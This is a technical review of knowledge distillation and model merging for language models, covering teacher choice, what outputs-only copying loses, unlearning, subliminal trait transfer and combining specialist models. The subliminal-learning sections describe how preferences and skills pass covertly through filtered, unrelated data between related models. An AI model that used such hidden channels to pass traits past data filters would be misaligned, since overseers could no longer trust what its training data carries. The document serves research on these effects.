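Yang and colleagues found no simple rule based on size or family for which teacher works best. All four Qwen students did best with a Qwen teacher, but so did the Llama student, so the Qwen students' results aren't clear evidence that kinship helps. The Llama student also did worse with Nemotron-Super, which Nvidia built from a Llama model, than with DeepSeek-R1. Results varied greatly among unrelated teachers too. All five students learned more from Mistral's Magistral-Small than from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, even though GPT-OSS-120B scored 17 points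 higher than Magistral-Small.

The researchers looked for a measure that would predict these results. Choosing the text that the student already found most probable worked badly, because very familiar text teaches little. They instead used a token's rank, its place in the student's list of likely next tokens, and its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. Their measure for a whole solution is

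total rank / total surprisal,

and lower is better. A token that the student ranks second with a probability of 10% scores 2/2.3, or 0.87. A token that it ranks first with 90% scores 9.5, and one that it ranks fiftieth with 0.1% scores 7.2. The best solutions therefore consist largely of steps that the student wouldn't usually take but already has among its leading options. The measure's rank correlation with the students' final scores averaged 0.86. It captures much the same two requirements that Li and colleagues identified for on-policy distillation, that a teacher should be compatible with the student and have something new to teach.

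There is some evidence that a student learns more easily from text written by a related model. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, compared nine teachers' answers to the same questions. For each correct answer, they estimated a "learning cost", meaning roughly how much the student would have to change to learn it. For a Qwen student, the answer with the lowest estimate came from a Qwen teacher about 99% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. For a Llama student, it came from the single Llama teacher 84.5% of the time on one set of questions and 92.0% on another, compared with 11.1% by chance.

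In a separate test, however, always taking the lowest-cost answer produced worse students than drawing at random from a group of low-cost answers, as the full method does. Hu and colleagues attribute this to noise in their estimates. Of the answers the full method selected, 64.0–67.3% came from other families. That share partly reflects the random draw and the fact that most of the teachers belonged to other families, so it doesn't show that unrelated answers suited the students better. But the test does suggest that a student can do well on mostly unrelated text, provided that the answers are correct and not too unfamiliar.

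### What reduces the mismatch

The usual first stage, training on the teacher's text, also reduces the mismatch. Li and colleagues tested this with the small Qwen3 base model as the student and Alibaba's finished 4-billion-weight model, the less compatible of the student's two teachers. After training on 200,000 of the teacher's answers, the student began on-policy distillation with much higher overlap with the teacher and finished with better scores than a student that had skipped this stage. It had also trained on far more of the teacher's output, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from compatibility. If the two models share a base, merging their weights is another way to raise overlap.

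Matching the wording of the teacher's training prompts can also help. The teacher JustRL-1.5B had trained on problems with a particular instruction attached. When Li and colleagues gave the student that instruction instead of their usual one, keeping the problems the same, both overlap and accuracy rose. Using problems from a teacher's own training data also helped, but it made the student's answers less varied, so they recommend mixing in other problems.

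Zhang and colleagues instead changed the loss, switching to the forward divergence wherever the student gave too little probability to the teacher's most likely tokens. Across three sizes of Qwen3 student, this raised average accuracy over ordinary on-policy distillation by 1.4 to 2.5 points in mathematics and 2.9 to 3.4 points in coding.

Wei and colleagues propose choosing, at every token, whichever of two teachers is more confident or closer to the student. On some tasks, this raised the chance of at least one success in several attempts by more than 10 percentage points compared with distillation from a fixed teacher. In the simplified model they use to explain why closeness matters, if two teachers are equally confident, the one whose internal representation of the text is closer to the student's gives a larger initial push, so the student approaches it in fewer steps.

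A more radical option is to stop training the student to imitate the teacher everywhere. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to determine which of the student's answers to reinforce, and used the teacher only to determine which tokens within those answers to reinforce most. They also cancelled the teacher's average disagreement with each answer, so that only its relative preferences counted, as in CompassOPD.

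One experiment used a Qwen3 teacher that averaged 59.0 on ten mathematics tests. With ordinary on-policy distillation, Qwen3-1.7B closed 26% of the gap to this teacher. R1-Distill-1.5B, a student of similar size from a different series, closed only 13%, rising from 31.7 to 35.3. Reinforcement learning alone, with no teacher, raised R1-Distill-1.5B to 36.9, and the combined method raised it to 40.0.

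## What is lost when only a model's outputs are copied?

A student can miss anything the teacher's outputs don't show during training, including knowledge that no prompt brought out and behaviour in situations the prompts didn't cover. A small student may also lack the capacity to learn everything the outputs do show. Copying the weights keeps all of the teacher's knowledge and behaviour. A student also sometimes picks up things nobody meant to pass on, such as a preference hidden in lists of numbers. This "subliminal learning" works best between related models, but a study from October 2026 also found it between unrelated ones, usually in a much weaker form.

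### Matching a teacher on some prompts

The earlier two-unit network A computes relu(x) − relu(−x), which always equals x. Suppose a student learns from A's outputs using only positive numbers as prompts. A student that computes relu(x) matches A on every prompt, so further training won't change it. But given −3, A outputs −3 and the student outputs 0. Copying A's weights would have preserved the unit for negative numbers, even though no prompt activated it.

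Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, calls distillation a "lossy projection" for this reason. Training minimises

average over prompts x in D of d(T(x), S(x)),

where T(x) and S(x) are the outputs of the teacher and student, d measures the difference between them, and D is the collection of prompts. Prompts outside D don't affect this average, and neither does anything that d ignores. If a developer compares only final answers, the student can match them all and still be more confident than its teacher when it is wrong, or refuse different requests.

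Ordinary test scores can hide such differences. Wang cites a study that tested distilled code models on programs rewritten to look different but do the same thing. The students had kept their accuracy on conventional tests, but under deliberate attacks their performance dropped by up to 285% more than their teachers' did. The study also found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy scores had missed.

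### Knowledge that stays in the teacher's weights

The clearest evidence that knowledge can stay behind comes from research on "unlearning", which tries to remove a dangerous or unwanted ability from a finished model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) compared models that had nearly identical outputs but different histories:

1. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the "oracle", on the English alone.
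2. They trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs in both languages, until almost no difference remained. They did the same with a new model that started from random weights.
3. They then fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 steps and measured how fast each one learned it.

The bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly, while the new model learned about as slowly as the oracle. The bilingual model's weights had evidently kept much of its Korean, although its outputs no longer showed it. The same thing happened when the unwanted ability was multiplication and division.

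In practice, developers have no oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues suppressed a model's Korean with standard unlearning methods and distilled the result into a new model with random starting weights. The student kept the English and relearned Korean much more slowly than its teacher, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen any. Missing prompts alone don't explain this, because the text used for distillation included Korean. The teacher's outputs on that text no longer reflected what its weights still held.

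Lee and colleagues see this as an advantage because it makes the removal of a dangerous ability harder to undo. They also report that the method works on a more realistic benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. But for anyone who wants to combine everything two models know, the missing ability is a loss, and it is hard to notice from outside. A company that suppresses an ability before release also keeps it, to some extent, from rivals who train on the released model's outputs.

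A student can still learn things the prompts don't ask about if it sees the teacher's probabilities. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a small transformer, the teacher, to add numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113). They trained it on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible problems and stopped while it was still mostly memorising answers. A student then trained on the teacher's probabilities (soft labels) for some of the memorised problems. With enough of these problems and a temperature of 10, the student also answered all the other memorised problems correctly. It did no better than the teacher on problems the teacher had never seen, so it hadn't simply worked out how to add.

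The soft labels had given the student enough information to reconstruct the teacher's whole function. In the simpler case of a linear teacher with 100 weights, there are 100 unknowns, so the teacher's exact raw scores on 100 independent inputs are enough to calculate them all. The student can then reproduce the teacher's answer to any input.

This worked in small networks when the student had the same design as its teacher, but it depended on the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, where soft labels are almost the same as hard ones, the student's results no longer depended on the teacher. A language model may have a trillion unknown weights, and many commercial services return only text. A student trained on that text is therefore unlikely to recover facts that nobody asked about, unless they happen to appear in the answers.

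### How often students agree with their teachers

Even on familiar kinds of input, students match their teachers less closely than the word "copy" suggests. In 2021, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, separated a student's accuracy from its fidelity, which is how closely it matches the teacher. One measure of fidelity is

agreement = number of inputs where both models rank the same answer first / number of inputs.

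Students agreed with their teachers on more than 99% of simple pictures of handwritten digits. On the photographs in CIFAR-100, a student with exactly the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it on only about 77% of test images. Too little capacity can't explain the disagreement, because the student would have matched the teacher exactly if it had the same weights.

Much of the problem was that training didn't find those weights. After the usual 300 passes through the data, the student agreed with the teacher on 79% of the very images it had trained on. After 5,000 passes, it agreed on 83%. To find out what would help, Stanton and colleagues started students part of the way towards the teacher:

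starting weights = λ × teacher's final weights + (1 − λ) × random weights.

With λ at 0.25 or below, the student settled on a different, worse solution. At 0.375, it agreed with the teacher on nearly 100% of the training data. Starting the student from the teacher's initial random weights made no difference to their agreement on the test data. To copy a teacher closely, a student therefore has to start near the teacher's trained weights, which an unrelated student can't do.

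Agreement also overstates how much the student has learned from the teacher, since two accurate models agree on most questions even if neither learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues compared students with a teacher they had not been trained on, and the agreement was often nearly as high as with their own teacher.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, tested this more thoroughly by training over 4,000 models. They compared each distilled student with an independently trained model and with a student whose teacher gave every answer the same probability and so contained no knowledge. On one set of photographs, the independent model disagreed with the teacher on 15.3% of test images and the distilled student on 15.1%. When the teacher fitted its training data less perfectly, distillation reduced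 disagreement much more, from 19.6% to 13.6%.

The student's agreement with the second teacher's wrong answers rose by about 12 points, far more than its agreement with the right ones. This is partly to be expected, because independent models already agree on many of the right answers, which leaves less room for agreement to rise. The "teacher" with no knowledge also produced the most accurate student, at 65.7%, compared with 64.4% for the best student of the real teacher and 64.0% for a model trained without a teacher. A student can therefore become more accurate during distillation without learning anything from its teacher.

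These results don't contradict the evidence from DeepSeek-R1's students. Here, teachers and students learned from the same labelled pictures, so the teachers had little to add, whereas R1 could solve many problems that its students couldn't. Fidelity is still linked to performance. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students that matched their teachers more closely gained more from distillation, though none matched them perfectly.

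In language models, too, a better student isn't necessarily a closer copy of its teacher. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, trained Qwen and Llama students on larger models from the same families. In mathematics, they found no significant correlation between a student's score and how often its answers matched its teacher's. Good students didn't always repeat the teacher's reasoning either, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers compared reasoning by overlap in wording, and the same proof can be written in quite different words.

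### What a smaller student has no room for

A student may also be too simple to represent what its teacher does. The earlier network with a single weight could learn f(x) = x. If the teacher computes |x| instead, which is x without its sign, no single weight works. A weight of 1 is wrong for negative numbers, and −1 is wrong for positive ones. If the prompts are spread evenly around zero, the weight with the lowest squared error is 0, so the student learns to output zero for everything, no matter how many prompts it trains on.

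Researchers call this the capacity gap. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) gives an example from particle physics, distilling large models that classify the sprays of particles from collisions. Distillation reduced the divergence between student and teacher in all 30 pairings, by more than half on average. The divergence fell least for the students with the fewest layers.

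A small student is especially limited in how many facts it can hold. Behrens and Zdeborová point to earlier work showing that the number of weights a model needs grows in proportion to the number of facts it memorises. If a teacher is already storing as many facts as it can, a student with a tenth of the weights can hold only about a tenth of them. A skill such as long division, by contrast, is one procedure that covers any number of problems. The limit matters more for pooling than for ordinary distillation, since a student that learns from ten specialists has to store the facts from all ten.

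Small students can gain a lot from distillation despite a capacity gap. In mathematics, Ramesh and colleagues found that distillation improved a Qwen model with half a billion weights by 10.4% over ordinary fine-tuning, and one with 7 billion by only 0.2%. The smaller model had much more to learn, and could still end up far below its teacher.

### A preference hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires something that its training data doesn't appear to contain. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) describes the main experiment. The researchers instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any reference to owls from the results and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. The copy then named owls as its favourite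 animal more often. The effect also occurred when the training data was computer code or written-out reasoning instead of numbers.

When the teacher and student came from different bases, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model, the preference didn't pass. Cloud and colleagues explained this with a mathematical result about models that share their starting weights. The main idea takes only a few lines. Let the student have weights w, and let the teacher have weights w + τ, where τ is a small change that includes the love of owls. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output on the training prompts changes when each weight changes. The two models' outputs then differ by about Jτ. With a squared-error loss and a learning rate η, one training step changes the student's weights by

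ηJᵀJτ.

The dot product of the student's update with the teacher's change, τ, measures whether the two point the same way. It equals η‖Jτ‖², which can't be negative. So imitating the teacher on any prompts, even lists of numbers, never moves the student away from τ and usually moves it closer.

A simple example is a model with two weights, a and b, both starting at zero. Its output on number prompts is a + b, and its preference for owls is a. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises a to 1, which also raises its output on number prompts to 1. A student with the same starting weights then trains only on the teacher's number outputs. This raises both weights equally until they add up to 1, so the student ends with a = b = 0.5 and half the teacher's preference for owls. An unrelated student might also start at zero and output a + b on number prompts, but have an owl preference of a − b. The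 same training brings its weights to 0.5 each, so it matches the teacher's number outputs but has no preference for owls.

The calculation guarantees that training pushes the student toward the teacher when the two share starting weights. It doesn't show that the trait will become visible, or that unrelated models can never pass one on. If the preference for owls had depended only on the outputs, the second student would have gained it too.

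### Why unrelated models might miss the signal

Blank and colleagues looked for the signal inside the models and found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts largely like a steering vector, a fixed list of values added to the model's internal activity. Training on the teacher's output gives the student a similar vector. The vector affects what the model writes about cats and, for no meaningful reason, which numbers it picks. Another model represents cats differently, so the same numbers shouldn't be linked to cats there.

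A June 2026 experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B tested whether the signal in one model's outputs carries over to the other. The researchers found vectors for ten animal preferences and emotions in each model. Adding a model's own vector made it better at predicting number lists it had written under the matching instruction. But OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting the lists Qwen had written, so the signal did not carry over. This result supports the explanation for why transfer fails, but it is only indirect evidence about what a student would learn, because neither model was trained on the other's text.

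*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) gives more evidence that the signal depends on accidental features of a model. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. Noise should have weakened the transfer if the numbers carried meaningful associations, such as nine for a cat's nine lives. It seems to have given the teacher and student more accidental features in common.

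Trait transfer isn't very precise, even between copies of a model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) tested related pairs and found that some other trait gained more than the teacher's own trait about 75% of the time. For example, a teacher told to prefer emerald could increase its student's preference for green more than for emerald.

### Counting letters from unrelated text

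*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., October 2026) showed that a skill can pass in the same way. The researchers trained a Qwen3.6 model to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, which raised its accuracy to 97.6%. It then answered 11,000 general questions, from which they had removed anything about counting letters or spelling. A fresh copy of the original model trained on these answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters. A control student, trained on an ordinary Qwen model's answers to the same questions, scored 26.6%. When the researchers restricted both rounds of training to one type of layer, the student reached 59.8%.

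Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, a student unrelated to the Qwen teacher, gained nothing from training on the teacher's answers. It scored 9.5% on letter counting, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% before any training. It could learn the skill, since it reached 80.9% when trained on it directly.

The student could already count letters, though badly. To test a new skill, Dubiński and colleagues created a small random network that turned four whole numbers into four others, and taught a Qwen model, the teacher, to predict its outputs. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in those outputs. Those of a related student trained on the teacher's lists of words and general answers explained 38%, compared with 27% for the best linear formula. But this required the teacher's probabilities. The predictions of a student trained on the text alone explained none of the variation,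 though it learned to answer with four numbers.

### Transfer without a shared start

Another October 2026 study, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo), found that a teacher can pass a preference to a student that doesn't share its starting weights. It used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models in which some versions differ only in their starting weights, their training text, or the order of that text. The researchers gave teachers a preference for an animal, trained students on filtered lists of numbers from those teachers, and measured the probability that each student would name that animal when asked for its favourite.

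The table shows how often the student's probability exceeded that of every control student. The last column gives the median gain, in percentage points, for only the runs where it did.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
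| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and text | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo, different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, students beat all the controls far more often than chance would explain. So the effect doesn't require a shared start, although using the same finished model makes it much stronger. In OLMo, sharing the training text mattered at least as much as sharing the starting weights. Two models that learn from the same text may develop some of the same accidental links between numbers and animals.

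Tang and colleagues also used on-policy distillation, with students writing ordinary text. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. In 13 of the 30, the teacher transmitted more of the preference than a teacher based on the student's own model did.

The text used for this second result contained no animal names, but the teacher's probabilities still included them, so a student could learn directly that "bear" should be more likely. When the researchers removed animal names from the loss in a related test, almost nothing transferred from the smallest Pythia model to a larger one, though some transfer remained between copies of the same model.

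### How far the results conflict

Tang and colleagues disproved the strong claim that subliminal learning requires a shared initialization. The failures with Nemotron and between GPT-4.1 and Qwen are still compatible with their findings, because only 14% of runs between Pythia and OLMo beat every control, and those gains were small. The letter-counting test could easily have missed a weak effect, since with 3,300 questions, chance alone could shift a score of 9.5% by about one point.

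The students' tasks also differed across the studies. A student can learn to favour an animal by raising the probability of one word, but to count letters it has to learn a procedure. Tang and colleagues used small base models, and in their cross-family tests the two models split text into tokens in similar ways. Their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that had damaged the student's general use of language. Dubiński and colleagues used much larger models that could follow instructions.

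Training settings also complicate the comparison. Blank and colleagues couldn't produce subliminal learning with a basic training algorithm, while Tang and colleagues managed it with the same algorithm at a much higher learning rate. A failed transfer may therefore mean only that nobody found the right settings. Nobody yet knows whether a skill can pass subliminally between large unrelated models, or how often small preferences do so in commercial training, where datasets are far larger and more varied.

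### Skills, facts, habits and values

A skill is the easiest thing to pass on deliberately. A few thousand examples can teach the student a general procedure that it can apply to new problems. The student's scores don't measure how it handles unusual cases that the examples left out. Subliminal transfer adds little for unrelated models, since the only direct test of transferring a skill this way found no gain.

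Facts are harder to copy. To pass on a million unconnected facts, a developer normally has to include each one in the training data, and the student needs room to store them. Developers can only request facts they know the teacher might have, so distillation between two models could miss discoveries that neither developer was aware of.

Students readily pick up a teacher's habits, including unwanted ones. R1's students picked up its use of "wait" and "maybe" along with its mathematics, and Mason-Williams and colleagues found that students copied mistakes more than correct answers. If the models are related, habits can also pass through data unrelated to those habits. Filtering the text is a poor safeguard in that case, and choosing an unrelated student is a better one, though it doesn't guarantee that no unwanted habits will pass.

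A model's outputs are an especially incomplete guide to its values, meaning what it favours or refuses across many situations. A student can learn to give its teacher's answers to familiar moral questions and still act differently where the examples gave no guidance, so matching answers would not prove that the two had the same values. A clean set of examples also would not prove that a related student had avoided its teacher's bad values. The evidence on subliminal transfer between unrelated models mainly covers favourite animals, trees and colours, and it falls far short of showing that a model's broader aims would pass to a rival's system.

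## When models share a base, does merging or distillation recover more?

Neither method always recovers more. When specialists have stayed close to their shared base, a carefully chosen merge can recover nearly as much as distillation, with far less computing. When they have drifted further, the simplest forms of both methods do badly, and the best results come from merging the specialists first and then distilling them into the merged model. A shared base therefore helps distillation too, so these results are a poor guide to distillation between unrelated models.

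### How developers combine their own specialists

A model that learns skills one after another through reinforcement learning tends to lose some of the earlier ones. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), most leading developers now avoid this by training a separate specialist for each skill and distilling them into one student. The specialists usually start from the same base and are the same size as the student. Developers can also train and test the specialists independently before combining them, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out.

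*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. A single student then learned from them through on-policy distillation with the reverse divergence. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports more than ten teachers.

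According to Hugging Face, the method's name, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, comes from Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten teachers. GLM-5 used on-policy distillation to repair a model after several rounds of reinforcement learning, with an earlier version of the same model as the teacher. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) lists Kimi K3 as another adopter.

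Hugging Face reports that the developers all give the same reason for choosing distillation: a teacher can score every token, while reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole attempt. This explains why they prefer distillation to more reinforcement learning, but not to merging. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) does give a reason not to merge, which is that averaging weights makes a model forget much of what it knew. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) adds that combining specialists often causes a "see-saw effect", in which one skill improves at another's expense.

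Some developers have chosen other methods. Xie and colleagues note that Microsoft fine-tuned MAI-Thinking-1 on text generated by its specialist models. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) reports that DeepSeek did the same for V3.2, the predecessor of V4, and that Cohere merged specialist models to make Command A.

### Specialists that stayed close to their base

In October 2026, Xie and colleagues at Apple and Duke University published the most careful comparison. They used reinforcement learning to train three specialists from each of four base models, which had 1.7 to 8 billion weights. In the "mixed" setting, the specialists learned to solve mathematics problems, follow instructions and query databases. In the "agent" setting, all three learned multi-step tasks: querying databases, shopping on a simulated website and doing chores in a text-based household.

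The researchers then combined each set of specialists by merging and by four kinds of distillation. They measured success by

recovery rate = 100 × student's total gain over the base / specialists' total gain over the base,

taking the best specialist's gain on each test. The table shows recovery rates for merging and two of the distillation methods. Fine-tuning used only the specialists' successful answers.

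| Base model | Setting | Best merge | Fine-tuning on specialists' text | On-policy distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mixed | 86.2% | 94.7% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Agent | 88.3% | 98.3% | 96.8% |
| Ministral-3-3B | Mixed | 99.7% | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| Ministral-3-3B | Agent | 77.6% | 95.1% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Mixed | 101.8% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Agent | 86.8% | 96.4% | 95.9% |
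| Qwen3-8B | Mixed | 98.9% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Agent | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.3% |

Averaged over the two settings, merging recovered 99.0% of the specialists' gains with Qwen3-8B and 87.3% with Qwen3-1.7B. Distillation was more consistent, since for any given model the four methods came within 3.5 points of one another in the mixed setting and 4.6 in the agent setting.

The methods differed much more in computing time. With Qwen3-8B, on-policy distillation took 14.8 times as many GPU-hours as fine-tuning in the mixed setting and 23.1 times as many in the agent setting, not counting the time to generate the fine-tuning text. Building a merge took minutes on an ordinary processor, but testing the candidate merges required GPUs.

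Fine-tuning did this well only after careful preparation. The choice of learning rate alone changed its validation score by up to 11.3 points, and keeping only successful answers raised its recovery rate by 6.5 to 7 points. When Xie and colleagues repeated four published comparisons with better-prepared fine-tuning, the advantage of on-policy distillation shrank every time. In one comparison, fine-tuning's score rose from the published 25.7 to 32.1, while on-policy distillation's rose from 31.2 to 32.6.

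Merging's 99% figure also depended on a search for a good merge. For Qwen3-8B, the researchers tried 13 combinations of method and settings in the mixed setting and six in the agent setting. A plain average of the three specialists recovered only 54% and 50% on the validation tests. Another merge in the mixed setting recovered 83% of the mathematics gain when the mathematics specialist's changes were multiplied by 1.3, but with a multiplier of 1.6 the merged model was much worse at mathematics than the base model.

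### Specialists that had drifted away

A month later, a group led by the Chinese video company Kuaishou reported very different results. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) took a Qwen model with 35 billion weights, about 3 billion of them active for any one token, and trained it further on their own data. From this shared starting model they made six specialists, each through large-scale fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The specialists' skills included general reasoning, interpreting images and carrying out business tasks with tools. The student was the shared starting model.

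| Model | Average score | Recovery rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student before combining | 70.10 | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on specialists' correct answers | 70.48 | 10.7% |
| Plain average of weights | 70.96 | 24.1% |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| Best merge | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| Full recipe | 73.57 | 97.0% |
| Specialists, each on its own skill | 73.67 | 100% |

The full recipe combines merging with distillation:

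1. Average the weights of the student and all six specialists, and use the result as the new student.
2. Choose training problems that a specialist solves and the original student doesn't, and later repeat the ones the new student gets wrong.
3. Give every specialist equal weight in the loss, however long its answers are.
4. Use a frozen copy of the merged model as an extra teacher, so that the student doesn't drift too far from it.
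5. If a skill still lags well behind, average its specialist into the student again and distil briefly.

Without the merged start, the first four steps recovered 71.4% instead of 91.3%. The merge itself recovered only 24.1%, so it helped mainly by making the later distillation more effective. It raised the initial token overlap between the student and the specialists by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, depending on the skill. Overlap here is counted over 32 tokens instead of 16.

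Merging also helped late in the process. After the first four steps, the student had recovered only 38% of the general-reasoning specialist's gain, and more distillation barely changed this. Averaging that specialist's weights into the student's again and training for ten more updates raised the figure to 92%, though two other skills fell by about a point.

These percentages make small differences look large. The specialists were only 3.57 points better than the student on average, so the best merge and the full recipe were less than two points apart. Four of the six skills were tested only on Kuaishou's private benchmarks.

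### Why the two studies disagree

Model size can't explain the difference. Merging worked better with larger models in the Apple and Duke study but did much worse in the Kuaishou study, whose model was larger still. However, the Kuaishou model activates only some of its weights for each token, so its size isn't directly comparable.

Overlap between the specialists' skills may be part of the explanation. Xie and colleagues recovered an average of 96.6% by merging the mixed specialists, but only 87.9% by merging the agent specialists, whose skills overlapped more. Several of Kuaishou's specialists also had related jobs, such as general and domain reasoning. Training two specialists to respond differently to similar inputs can change the same weights in incompatible ways. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) describes such a conflict in online shopping. No merge Shopify tested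 significantly improved recommendations without significantly harming search. A form of distillation that also trained on the correct items improved recommendations with no detectable harm to search.

Liang and colleagues put most emphasis on how far the specialists had drifted from their base. Reinforcement learning tends to keep a specialist close to its base, and all of Xie and colleagues' specialists were trained that way. Kuaishou's had also gone through large-scale fine-tuning. To test how drift affects merging, Liang and colleagues moved the student's weights in a straight line towards each specialist's. Business understanding improved early on the line, but general reasoning and business tasks gained little, or got worse, until the weights were close to the specialist's. In an average of seven models, each specialist's share is only one-seventh, too small to bring out those skills.

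Theory also suggests that merging and distillation should give similar results near the base. Suppose that the specialists all lie in the same low-loss region. *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the distillation loss is then approximately quadratic, and that the lowest point of this approximation is a weighted average of the specialists. If each weight is treated separately, its best value is

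w = (F₁w₁ + … + F_Nw_N) / (F₁ + … + F_N),

where F_k measures how strongly specialist k's outputs depend on that weight. If one specialist has a weight of 1.0 with F = 3 and another has 1.4 with F = 1, the merged weight is 1.1. In this approximation, merging jumps straight to the place that distillation would reach by training. The approximation gets worse as the specialists move apart, and then only further training can find a good solution.

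Differences in tuning probably widened the gap between the studies. Liang and colleagues report one fixed setting for each merging method, while Xie and colleagues searched for good settings. Kuaishou's 24.1% for a plain average is more comparable to Apple and Duke's 50–54% than to their 99%. Distillation has also beaten fixed merges in image generation. In *FlowMap-OPD* (2026), three standard merges scored below the specialists on every task, and distillation beat the best merge on all three tasks in both models tested.

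Liang and colleagues also used the same learning rate for fine-tuning as for on-policy distillation. The best rates for fine-tuning in the Apple and Duke study were 2 to 20 times higher, so Kuaishou's 10.7% may be due more to this choice than to fine-tuning itself. The 30.0% for plain on-policy distillation is due to other choices as well as drift. When Liang and colleagues changed their own recipe to weight every token equally, as the plain method does, its recovery rate fell from 91.3% to 60.7%.

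### Testing the drift explanation

*No Pain, More Gain* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a study from KAIST and the Korean company Kakao, allows a cleaner test because its specialists were not all trained the same way. The team made five specialists from one Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, using reinforcement learning for finance and following instructions, and fine-tuning for tool use, law and medicine. Liang and colleagues later ran their own tests in the same setting. The table gives the share of each specialist's gain that the combined model regained, calculated from the scores in the two papers. "Overlap" is the specialist's token overlap with the student before any merging or distillation.

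| Specialist | Overlap | Plain average | On-policy distillation, Kim and colleagues | On-policy distillation, Liang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | 84.1% | 62% | 96% | 93% |
| Following instructions | 76.9% | 38% | 93% | 98% |
| Tool use | 69.2% | 8% | 4% | 77% |
| Law | 68.7% | 41% | 25% | 18% |
| Medicine | 66.2% | 20% | −4% | −21% |

On-policy distillation worked very well with the two specialists closest to the student and badly with the law and medicine specialists, which supports the drift explanation. The merging results fit this pattern less well, since the plain average recovered slightly more of the law specialist's gain than of the instruction-following specialist's.

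Models can learn even when overlap is low. The two groups used different versions of the distillation loss, and the recovery rate for tool use rose from 4% to 77%. The failures in law and medicine may also have a cause other than drift. Both subjects depend heavily on facts, which the reverse divergence passes on poorly, as Tang and Yang's experiment with invented facts showed. Five specialists are too few to separate the effect of drift from the effect of the subject.

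Kim and colleagues also found that starting on-policy distillation from an equal merge raised average recovery across the five skills from 42.8% to 53.8%. Their own method, which merges repeatedly during distillation, recovered 86.9%. Every 25 updates, they test the student and add 0.3 times a specialist's task vector for any skill with 60% or less recovered. Adding the same total amounts before distillation recovered 79.0%, but adding them afterwards recovered only 23.3%, which was worse than not merging at all. The student seems to need further training to use what a merge adds.

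An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests why it helps to start from a merged student. Students began medical answers, and the medical specialist completed them. The specialist was right more often when it continued a merged student's text than when it continued text from a student fine-tuned on the specialists' answers, even though the two students scored about the same on their own. A merged student apparently writes text that its teachers can continue well, so the scores they give that text are more useful for training it.

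The second merge-then-distil study casts some doubt on the idea that more training makes specialists harder to merge. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used five specialists in images and text from the Chinese retailer JD.com. Like Kuaishou's, they had all gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An equal merge still closed 74% of the gap between the base model and the best specialists, raising the average score from 58.1 to 67.6. Fifty updates of on-policy distillation then raised it to 69.8, or 92% of the gap. Distillation that started from the base model reached only 66.5 after 50 updates and 67.7 after 200.

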